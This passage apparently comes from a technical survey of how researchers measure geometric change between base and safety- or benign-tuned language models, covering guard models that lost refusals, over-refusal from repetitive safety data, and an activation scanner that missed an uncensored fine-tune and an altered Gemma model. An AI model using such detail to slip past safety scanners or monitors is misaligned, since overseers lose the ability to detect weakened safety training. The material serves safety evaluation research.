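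Overfitting the rotation can also hide a real change between a base model and its tuned version. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, while an activation matrix for 1,000 prompts has only 4.1 million entries. Suppose tuning adds a small random vector to every activation, spread evenly over all dimensions. With N prompts and d dimensions, only about N/(2d) of the squared change remains after alignment. That is 12% here, so a true distance of 0.10 would come out as 0.035. The raw distance would still be about 0.10, because it fits no rotation.

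### Why real activations suffer less

Real activations vary mostly in a few directions rather than equally in all of them, so the effective dimension D replaces d in the CKA formula. If D is 20, unrelated activations on 1,000 prompts have a CKA of about 0.02. With exactly 20 equally strong directions, NBS would be about 0.12. Real layers also have many weak directions, which NBS weights more heavily than CKA does, so their NBS baseline is probably higher than 0.12.

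*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that the bias in CKA grows with a representation's intrinsic dimension. Billa used 290 inputs for models with at least 768 dimensions, so the bias would differ between layers if their effective dimension does, which could distort a depth profile.

Tang and colleagues measured the effect in the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models, using layer 18 activations at the last token of each of 200 questions. Correcting the bias lowered the average CKA between a base model and its own tuned version from 0.843 to 0.801, and between unrelated models from 0.718 to 0.646, which are far smaller corrections than for random clouds.

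The corrected scores for unrelated models are still high, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar representations. Base Qwen3-1.7B was closer to base Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own tuned version (0.674). A CKA of 0.67 therefore doesn't show that tuning left a model mostly intact.

### A less biased estimate of Procrustes distance

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) traced the bias to the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance. The two traces in the Procrustes formula are easy to estimate, but chance correlations inflate the nuclear norm, so the distance comes out too small. For two unrelated round clouds with d dimensions and N prompts, where N is much larger than d, the paper's result implies an NBS of about 0.85√(d/N). With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 prompts, that is still 0.17. In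 such cases, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

Their remedy estimates the nuclear norm of the true cross-covariance C without computing singular values directly. This norm is the trace of the square root of CCᵀ. The method approximates it with a weighted sum of the traces of whole powers of CCᵀ. Each of those traces has an unbiased estimate, computed from products whose terms each come from a different prompt. The user sets a limit on the bias, and the method chooses the weights that minimize the variance within that limit. It also gives a confidence interval.

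This remedy makes the estimate noisier. Pospisil and colleagues compared groups of 40 neurons from the visual cortex of mice. With 400 images, the interval for the similarity ran from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, it narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. In a comparison they set up to have a true similarity of 1, the new estimate was further from the truth than the ordinary one. Tuned models are often very similar to their base models, so the remedy may help least in the comparisons that safety evaluators need to make.

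Their tests on subsets of neurons from two image classifiers also complicate the argument about dimension, because the bias tended to be smaller when the effective dimension was higher, with a correlation of −0.31. An evaluator should not rely on the effective dimension alone to decide how many prompts are enough.

Xiong and colleagues warn that resampling the data gives unreliable error bars for their unbiased estimate of the distance between kernel matrices when that distance is near zero. A quick check for any of these measures is to compute it on 250, 500 and 1,000 prompts. If the distance is still rising at 1,000, the comparison needs more prompts.

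### Baselines that make a score readable

Shuffling the prompts gives the score that two models would get with no relationship between them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a correction that works for any similarity measure. They keep X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y 200 times and recompute the score each time. The score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold τ, and the corrected score is

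(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below the threshold set to zero. An NBS of 0.97 becomes 0.50 if τ is 0.94, but 0.96 if τ is 0.30.

The correction can overturn a conclusion. Earlier work had found that language models become more similar to vision models as they grow more capable. On 1,024 captioned images, Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and Procrustes similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.39 after correction. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers from which to pick the best match, and both inflate the uncorrected score. To correct for picking the best match, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to every layer and pick again. Someone who searches 32 layers and reports the one that changed most should repeat that search in every baseline.

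The shuffle test is easy for a base model and its tuned version to pass, since almost any tuned model is related to its base. A stricter test shuffles prompts only within the harmful group and within the harmless group. This preserves the broad contrast between the two groups, so it shows how much of the similarity comes from that contrast alone.

Repeating the training with other random seeds shows how much a result varies by chance. Billa did this three times for two models. The slope was 0.269 with a standard deviation of 0.008 for hidden-word prediction in BERT-base, and 0.424 with a standard deviation of 0.136 for SimCSE in Pythia-160M. A difference of 0.1 between two training recipes would therefore be meaningful for the BERT-base result but could easily be chance for the Pythia-160M one. Switching the prompts to Wikipedia sentences lowered the BERT-base slope for hidden-word prediction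 from 0.265 to 0.207, although the five objectives stayed in the same order.

The most useful baseline for safety fine-tuning is probably a benign fine-tune of the same base model, with the same method, learning rate, number of steps and amount of text, but no refusals in the data. It shows how much distance training produces regardless of content. The residuals from Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of that distance. At the feed-forward output of layer 18, ordinary adapters trained on mathematics and medicine had an average residual of 0.181, so a residual of 0.15 at the same point in a safety-tuned model would be unremarkable.

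The evaluator should make this comparison separately on harmful and harmless prompts, because harmless ones can dilute a change in refusal. If the safety-tuned model's representations moved further than the benign model's only on harmful prompts, that would be much better evidence of a safety-specific change than a large overall distance. The evaluator should also test whether the benign model still refuses harmful requests, because Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken refusals.

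## Guard models that lost their refusals, and models trained on repeated refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken guard models, the classifiers that developers place around a chatbot to label content as safe or unsafe. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, the dataset that Cao and colleagues used on chat models. One guard model went from refusing 85% of harmful requests to refusing none, and its CKA with the original fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The zero probably means that the tuned model had stopped responding to its input, so this may not be a clear case of geometry and safety failing together.

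### Three guard models tuned on ordinary instructions

The models were Granite Guardian 3.0-2B from IBM, LlamaGuard-3-8B from Meta, and WildGuard, a version of Mistral-7B. Hossain and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 4-bit weights for three epochs, or about 190 steps. They compared last-token activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Only 38 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones were distinct, and the CKA calculation used 64 of the 80. They counted refusals by searching for keywords in the answers to 20 harmful prompts, so each answer changes the refusal rate by five percentage points.

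They also tested a remedy. It finds 32 directions that dominate the original model's activations on the 80 prompts, giving extra weight to the direction that separates harmful from harmless. During tuning, it penalizes changes in the activations along these directions, and the penalty grows when its gradient conflicts with the task gradient.

The table gives the results at the last layer. "Class distance" is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless activation.

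| Guard model | Refusals | Unclear answers | Class distance | Raw cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85% | 15% | 12.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian, tuned | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, tuned with penalty | 75% | 20% | 11.36 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard, original | 5% | 90% | 12.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard, tuned | 15% | 75% | 9.97 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
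| LlamaGuard, tuned with penalty | 25% | 65% | 11.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, original | 35% | 65% | 11.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard, tuned | 5% | 90% | 7.94 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, tuned with penalty | 20% | 80% | 8.64 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

The refusal column is a poor measure of how well these models do their intended task. LlamaGuard normally answers with a label such as "unsafe", which a search for refusal phrases can miss. This may be why 90% of the original model's answers counted as unclear.

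### A CKA of zero

CKA is zero only if no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other. Even unrelated models rarely score that low on a small set of prompts. With 58 different prompts and an effective dimension of 20, the formula for unrelated activations gives a CKA of about 0.26. After a short round of adapter training, a model should have a much higher CKA with its original than that.

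Most likely, the tuned Granite model's activations stopped varying with the prompt. Centring then turns Y into a matrix of zeros, and CKA becomes 0/0. Code often avoids this error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0. The class distance of 0.00 fits this explanation, and so does the raw cosine of 0.00 if the activations were all zeros, perhaps because of a numerical fault. This is an inference from the table, but a plot of the same layer gives a class distance of 0.04 instead of exactly zero.

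Hossain and colleagues conclude instead that fine-tuning overwrote the directions most critical to safety, because they report that 77% of the change in activations lay within the 32 safety directions. But if the tuned activations were all zeros, the change would be the original activations with the sign reversed. The 77% would then be the share of the original activations that lay within those directions, and would not show what training targeted.

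Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) has the same problem, since it also divides by the size of the centred Y. An evaluator should print that size before trusting any normalized score. If the size is close to zero, the model has a more basic fault than a loss of safety. Hossain and colleagues describe the tuned model's answers as incoherent and off-topic, and they don't report testing whether it could still do ordinary tasks.

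### Similar CKA, opposite effects on safety

The other two guard models are more informative because they still worked. Both had a CKA of 0.83, but LlamaGuard's refusals rose from 1 to 3 out of 20 prompts, while WildGuard's fell from 7 to 1.

A larger test of WildGuard gives better evidence. Hossain and colleagues ran harmful requests from four public test sets and had LlamaGuard judge the results. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original, 17.1% after tuning and 3.6% after tuning with the penalty. The two tuned versions are almost equally similar to the original, with CKAs of 0.83 and 0.86, but the first is nearly twice as vulnerable as the original and the second is less than half as vulnerable. Nobody could sensibly use a CKA threshold to approve one and reject the other.

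Hossain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CKA predicts safety better than how far activations moved. Their main evidence is the penalized Granite model, whose activations moved a long way while its CKA recovered to 0.98 and its refusal rate to 75%. But the penalty held activations in place on the same prompts they used to calculate CKA, so a high CKA was to be expected. They also recommend CKA as an early warning during training, but report it only for finished models.

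LlamaGuard's raw cosine is 0.12, but its CKA is 0.83, so centring the activations and ignoring rotations removed most of the measured difference. A large average shift or a rotation could explain this, and the raw cosine of the centred activations would have shown which.

According to the paper, Granite collapsed because guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them more fragile than chat models. But chat models can lose nearly as much. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) starts with chat models that resisted every attack in its test set. After the models were tuned on 100 benign examples chosen for low conflict with the safety gradient, attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time. A penalty tied to gradient conflict may therefore not be enough everywhere.

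### Reasoning data and harmful compliance

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, give a cleaner example of benign training that weakened safety. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. They then computed CKA at every layer, separately on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

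| Model and layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 |
| 3B, last layer | 0.459 | 0.472 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 |
| 7B, last layer | 0.674 | 0.576 |

At the last layer, where Raju and Hossain and colleagues took their measurements, the 3B model changed about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, and the 7B model changed more on harmless ones. Only the middle layers changed more on harmful prompts. Checking just the last layer would have shown a large change but no evidence linking it to safety.

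The middle-layer difference is suggestive, but it could also arise because harmful requests resemble each other more than Alpaca instructions do. Centred measures divide the change by how much a set of prompts varies, so the same absolute change would lower CKA more for the harmful requests. Computing the same two numbers for a fine-tuned model that stayed safe would test this explanation.

Several of Zhu and colleagues' models stayed relatively safe after fine-tuning. The same reasoning data made Qwen2.5-14B slightly safer and cut harmful compliance in Gemma 3 4B from 12.7% to 5.0%. Tuning the 3B model on a different mathematics dataset raised harmful compliance only to 12.7%. Penalizing movement along a safety direction brought the 3B and 7B models back to roughly their original rates. The paper doesn't report CKA for any of these models, so we can't tell whether CKA would have separated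 the safe fine-tunes from the unsafe ones.

### Training on repeated refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to repetitive refusals in the training data. In WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the answers are distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. The figure is 10.3% in the safety part of Tülu 3, the collection used for training in the paper.

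They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples at a time, varying the share of safety data from 0% to 100%. They then measured false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. One of the paper's examples is "How can I smash my exam next week?"

Liu and colleagues built a tool called FlowLens to examine the geometry. It records the residual stream at every layer for the last token of each prompt, stacks these vectors in one matrix and finds its principal components. The alignment score is the cosine between a principal component of the tuned model and the same component of the model trained without safety data.

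| Share of safety data | Alignment score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 shares of safety data that Liu and colleagues tested, the score's correlation with false refusals is −0.94. Much of this is expected, since both follow the share of safety data, which has a correlation of 0.87 with false refusals. But the score does seem to add some information beyond the share, because false refusals dipped for a while above 50% before rising again, and the score recovered slightly over the same range.

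The starting rate of 63% is odd for a model that had seen no safety data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports over-refusal rates on XSTest of 6.0% for the base Llama-3.1-8B and 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning. Some refusals may have remained in the ordinary Tülu data, or the column may not be a plain rate.

Liu and colleagues also had a rough benign control. They trained models on single kinds of data and compared each with components shared across models. The safety model scored 0.84 and the general ones scored over 0.98, so ordinary training of the same size disturbed the shared components far less. They did not try safety data with varied wording, so their results cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of learning to refuse.

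### Whether variance really became concentrated

Liu and colleagues report that more safety data concentrated the variance of the activations in a few components, and that this caused the false refusals. The paper does not tabulate those variances. The alignment score depends on a component's direction, which can change while its share of the variance stays the same. The score also may not use the leading component, because it is defined for the component whose number equals the estimated dimension of the data, which Liu and colleagues round to three.

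The paper's remedy makes the explanation harder to assess. It adds a term to the training loss that, according to the abstract, penalizes concentration, but the printed formula is minus the share of variance in the top components, so minimizing it rewards concentration. Training with this term raised the 1B model's score on XSTest from 0.51 to 0.86, where higher is better, and its safety scores rose too. If the formula is correct, more concentration went with fewer false refusals, which contradicts the proposed mechanism, but there is no contradiction if the sign is a misprint. The paper could have settled this by reporting the variance shares before and after training.

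Suppose that variance did become concentrated. A rotation-invariant measure should then register the change, although Liu and colleagues did not compute one. Rotating activations cannot alter the share of variance in each principal component. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the base model's shares, from largest to smallest, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the tuned model's. Then

NBS ≤ √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …

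with equality when the two kernel matrices have the same eigenvectors in the same order. If the leading share rises from 30% to 60% and the other components shrink in proportion, NBS can be at most 0.953. The normalized Procrustes distance is then at least 0.31, however well the two models align. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over 19 components, CKA can be at most 0.943.

The distance is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of the change. An evaluator could show the direction by also printing each model's effective dimension, which falls from 8.6 to 2.7 in this example.

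A normal comparison at one layer is less certain to find the concentration. FlowLens pools all layers, and the average length of an activation in the 1B model grows about a hundredfold from the first layer to the last. FlowLens's leading components may therefore mostly describe how activations change with depth, which a single-layer matrix doesn't contain.

Some separate evidence suggests that safety training changes activations along only a few directions. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the change has an effective rank of 1 throughout the first ten layers. That change could concentrate variance in one direction, unless it is a constant shift.

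### Which changes first

These comparisons use only finished models, so they can't show whether geometry changed before behaviour. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tracked both during training, but they compared the models with people rather than with their base models. They measured how well the similarities between a model's activations for different actions, such as a killing and a slap, matched similarities calculated from human moral judgements.

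One of their methods trained Qwen3-8B to raise this match directly, without supervising its answers. Successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 26.2% to 14.7%. Over 20 checkpoints and the starting model, the match explained 86% of the variation in attack success. Late in training, the match fell partway back and attacks became more successful again. This reversal is better evidence of a link than if both had only trended in one direction, but it comes from one run that optimized the geometry on purpose.

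By contrast, preference training on the same judgements barely changed the match with human judgements, while attack success rose by 11.4 points. Monitoring only this match would have missed the loss of safety. Li and colleagues did not measure the trained model's distance from the base model.

Fast drift is another obstacle to early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks drift along seven trait directions. When training updated every weight, the drift reached its full size by step 10. After that, its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed.

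### No direct test so far

No study on arXiv appears to have measured Procrustes distance or Bures fidelity before and after safety training alone while also counting refusals. The closest is the raw-distance comparison in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, where direct preference optimization moved the activations less than supervised training on refusals did and improved safety only modestly. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that preference optimization keeps representations closer to the original model's, and links this to shallower safety. Both results fit the idea that larger changes in geometry go with larger changes in behaviour. But the methods also differ in how much they change the weights, so the distance may again reflect the amount of training more than its content.

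*AEGIS* (2026) penalizes a Bures distance while fine-tuning a robot-control model, to keep activations near their original distribution. The distance compares feature covariances, simplified to one variance per neuron, and a separate term measures the shift in mean activation. The same calculation would work on a chat model before and after safety training, but *AEGIS* has no refusal counts to compare with the distance because its model controls a robot.

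## Studies that follow refusal directions and features

A distance over the whole activation space weights the difference between harmful and harmless requests by its share of the variance, which may be tiny. The main alternative is to choose that difference in advance and measure only it. This can reveal changes that would barely affect a Procrustes distance, but it misses some models that comply with nearly every harmful request.

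### Scanning for altered safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which checks whether someone has altered a model's safety training. AMS uses pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. There are 16 pairs for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse.

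The scanner records the activation at each prompt's last token. From the two groups' averages it computes a direction v of length 1, just as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Projecting an activation onto v gives one number per prompt, and the score is

separation = (average harmful projection − average harmless projection) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. AMS tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the highest score. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0.

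Because s measures spread only along v, a distinction can score highly even if it accounts for little of the total variance. In the earlier deletion example, removing a component with 1% of the variance lowered normalized Bures similarity (NBS) only to 0.995. If that component were the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, removing it would reduce their separation to chance level.

The separation expected by chance is above zero because the same 32 prompts supply both the direction and the score. With n unrelated prompts per group and an effective dimension of D, random labels would give a separation of about √(2D/n), or 1.6 when n = 16 and D = 20. Matching the prompts in pairs lowers this figure, and scoring on fresh prompts would remove the bias.

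Messenger tested 14 models: seven instruction-tuned models, two base models, two models whose refusal direction someone had altered, and three "uncensored" fine-tunes. The table shows nine of them. Compliance is the share of 20 harmful requests that a model answered. Messenger judged this by searching for refusal phrases near the start of each response, which probably overstates compliance for base models because they can ramble without refusing or helping.

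| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on data without refusals | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal direction altered | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
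| Gemma-2-9B, refusal direction altered | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |

Two of the models were trained to hold conversations on data from which the developer had filtered out refusals. Their separations were 1.32 and 1.38, not far above those of the base models and well below those of most chat models. So the score seems to respond to safety training in particular, whereas whole-space distances have so far mostly tracked the amount of training. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only two models by one developer, and the interval for one model's separation reaches 4.08.

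The intervals are wide for all models and concepts, and 26 of the 42 include the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger warns that the scores are biased upward, and the score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lies above its interval. But the scores for both base models lie below theirs, so the bias isn't always upward.

### What the scanner misses

To test the thresholds, Messenger left out each model in turn, set the thresholds from the other 13 and classified the one left out. This gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. Two of the four errors are arguably errors in the labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct was labelled an ordinary chat model but classified as critical, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The altered Llama model was classified as critical instead of getting a warning, and it complied with 93%.

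The test wrongly passed the altered Gemma model and the uncensored fine-tune, which both complied with almost everything. Across the 14 models, separation correlated with compliance at −0.546, but the rank correlation of −0.423 was not statistically significant. Among the six ordinary chat models that passed, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.04. The score can help identify a model whose safety training is missing, but it doesn't show how reliably a working model refuses.

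The altered Gemma model kept its separation while its refusal direction rotated. Rotating the activations doesn't change the separation, so the score would also fail to detect the flipped refusal axis from the earlier example. AMS therefore has an optional second check that compares the model with a clean copy. It requires the cosine between their directions to be above 0.8 and the separation to have changed by no more than 20%.

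The altered Llama model clearly fails this check, with a cosine of 0.55 and a 41% fall in separation. The Gemma model passes under the published rule at the layer AMS selects, where its cosine is 0.83 and its separation fell by about 15%, although Messenger counts it as detected. It fails only at some other layers, where the cosine drops as low as 0.70. Messenger reports no comparison between a chat model and a harmless fine-tune of it, so the check's false alarm rate is unknown.

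The uncensored fine-tune is harder to detect. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried, from 20% to 90% of the model's depth, and Messenger describes its refusal direction as intact. Training may have changed only the last block or the output head, which would explain this result, but Messenger did not verify it.

### The refusal direction during fine-tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the refusal direction differs between base and post-trained models, and that the base model's refusal direction has limited effect in the post-trained model. The truthfulness direction stays highly similar and still works after post-training. A rotation of the whole space would probably have moved both directions, so the change looks specific to refusal.

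Ordinary instruction tuning can move the refusal direction again. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch and strongly in the deeper layers.

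They then tested whether the drift contributes to the loss of safety. They added a penalty on |y · r − x · r| at every layer and answer token, where r is the original refusal direction, x is the token's activation before tuning and y is its activation during tuning. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the new task. A penalty about ten times stronger made the model even safer but worse at the new task. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also help simply by limiting how much the model changes.

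Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, follow several refusal directions at once. Let the columns of B₀ be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the original model's refusal subspace, and let B_t hold the same for a later checkpoint. Their measure is

drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_* / k

The Procrustes formula uses the same nuclear norm, and 2k times this drift is the squared Procrustes distance between the two sets of vectors. But the alignment here removes only the arbitrary choice of vectors within each subspace. It doesn't rotate the neuron axes, so the drift rises if the refusal subspace rotates within the activation space.

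The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Drift rose, activations on harmful prompts became weaker within the original subspace, and attacks succeeded more often. All three changed steadily during training, so the number of training steps might have predicted attack success just as well. The researchers also penalized changes within the subspace while tuning Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on ordinary tasks, which kept attack success close to that of the original models.

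The drift measure ignores signs, so a refusal direction that reversed completely would have a drift of zero. Du and colleagues' cosine has the same problem, because they judge drift by the cosine's absolute value. Their penalty avoids the problem, since a projection that goes from +1 to −1 has changed by 2.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far a direction can turn when safety fails. Harmful fine-tuning of code-writing models turned their harmfulness directions by 54.4 degrees on average. The probability that an answer opened with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. With a defence during training, the directions turned by 20.4 degrees on average and the probability ended at 0.34–0.77. AMS's limit of 0.8 corresponds to 37 degrees, between the two averages.

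The estimated refusal direction can vary even when the model hasn't changed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* recomputed it from resampled prompts and usually found a cosine above 0.9 with the original estimate, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of tuned Qwen3-8B models. A cosine cutoff of 0.8 could therefore flag a model only because different prompts were used.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also change the layer and token position at which the usual search finds the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 chat model tuned on medical data, adding the original direction at the new layer reduced an automated attack's success score from 31 to 4. The original direction still worked, but comparing the models only at the original layer could have given a misleading picture of the change.

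### Sparse features

Choosing a direction requires knowing what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations. It approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector, d₁, d₂ and so on are the features, and nearly all the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on are zero. A typical dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 100 are active at a time. Many respond to something that people can name, such as Python code or an apology.

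In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used such dictionaries to compare an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B before and after further training. Chopra trained separate copies on different tasks, including one on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, so this is one of the few experiments on safety data alone. The table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, and between their feature strengths.

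| Training data | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable even though the features change a lot. Some of the gap between the two cosines probably comes from how they are computed. The activations are uncentred, and if an unchanged common component makes up 90% of their squared length, removing it lowers a cosine of 0.980 to 0.80. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before computing features, which may remove much of that component.

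Features also switch on and off at a threshold. If a feature needs a strength of 1.00 to become active, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 sets it to zero. Small changes in activations can therefore produce large changes in features. Adding random noise of the same size as the training change would show how much of the divergence the threshold explains, but Chopra doesn't report such a test.

The divergence isn't specific to safety. Training on refusals changed the activations least of the three and changed the features about as much as training on mathematics did. Chopra did not count refusals before and after training.

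Chopra also reports that safety training disrupts early layers most, based on 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these counts reflect the number of unusual directions of change, since the method keeps ten features for each direction and found three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines instead show more change at layer 22.

A more basic objection is that an autoencoder trained on the original model may represent the tuned model's activations inaccurately. If tuning creates a concept that is missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, the autoencoder can only encode it using features for other concepts or omit it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Autoencoders trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations only about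 7–9% worse, and most of that loss came from the switch to chat text rather than the change of model. This weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, because a small reconstruction error can still contain an important new direction.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. To test this on refusal, they took the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only five features were in both lists. They then combined the features in each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

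| Direction | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers after erasing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from chat model's features | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Built from base model's features | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Erasing the direction built from the chat model's features worked about as well as erasing the true refusal direction. So features that the base model already had, and that respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, help control refusal.

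The comparison between the two lists is harder to interpret, because the direction built from chat features is closer to the true refusal direction and would probably have a larger effect whichever features it used. A fairer test would compare directions with similar cosines to the refusal direction, such as 64 base features (0.34) against 16 chat features (0.37). A cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, so the experiment doesn't rule out a new component.

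A dictionary trained on both models favours neither. A crosscoder is such a dictionary, in which each concept has one direction in the base model and another in the tuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) study crosscoders in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. As the title indicates, the pressure towards sparsity can create artifacts.

### Is there a subspace for safety?

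All these methods assume that some directions matter more for safety than others. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models.

Most of their tests concern weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's and took the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change within those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than random directions did, but also more of the harmfulness. When they trained on a mixture of both and removed those directions, performance in mathematics and harmfulness both fell, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general.

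They also compared activations on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. For each set, they found the subspace that holds most of the activations' squared length, then measured how much the subspaces overlapped. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the mathematics problems.

This doesn't contradict AMS, because two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate. In the flipped-axis example, the base model's two harmful prompts span the whole plane, and so do its two harmless ones. Their subspaces therefore overlap completely, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety is not linearly separable is too strong, because they did not fit a readout. Cao and colleagues fit one, and it separated harmful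 from harmless requests well.

The findings are less consistent on whether protecting a few directions can preserve safety without reducing task performance. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that it can, but they chose directions by their link to refusal, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues chose them by the size of the weight change. Du and colleagues' strong penalty reduced task performance, as one would expect if safety and general ability share directions.

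The amount of sharing seems to vary between models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, pushing activations along the refusal direction reduced a supervised Llama model's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, while the equivalent Gemma model's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%.

### Training methods that concentrate or spread refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* also compares three ways of teaching refusal to the same base models: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and preference training. The training data mixed safety examples with ordinary instructions. To find the components that control refusal, the researchers replaced a component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one and measured the effect on the answer.

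In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect on refusal was one attention head after supervised training and one feed-forward block after training with reasoning. After preference training, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma-2-9B, both supervised and preference training spread it fairly evenly, so the training method alone doesn't determine the pattern. Where refusal depends on a few components, a small change to the weights could probably remove it, and the distance measured over the whole representation space might then be small.

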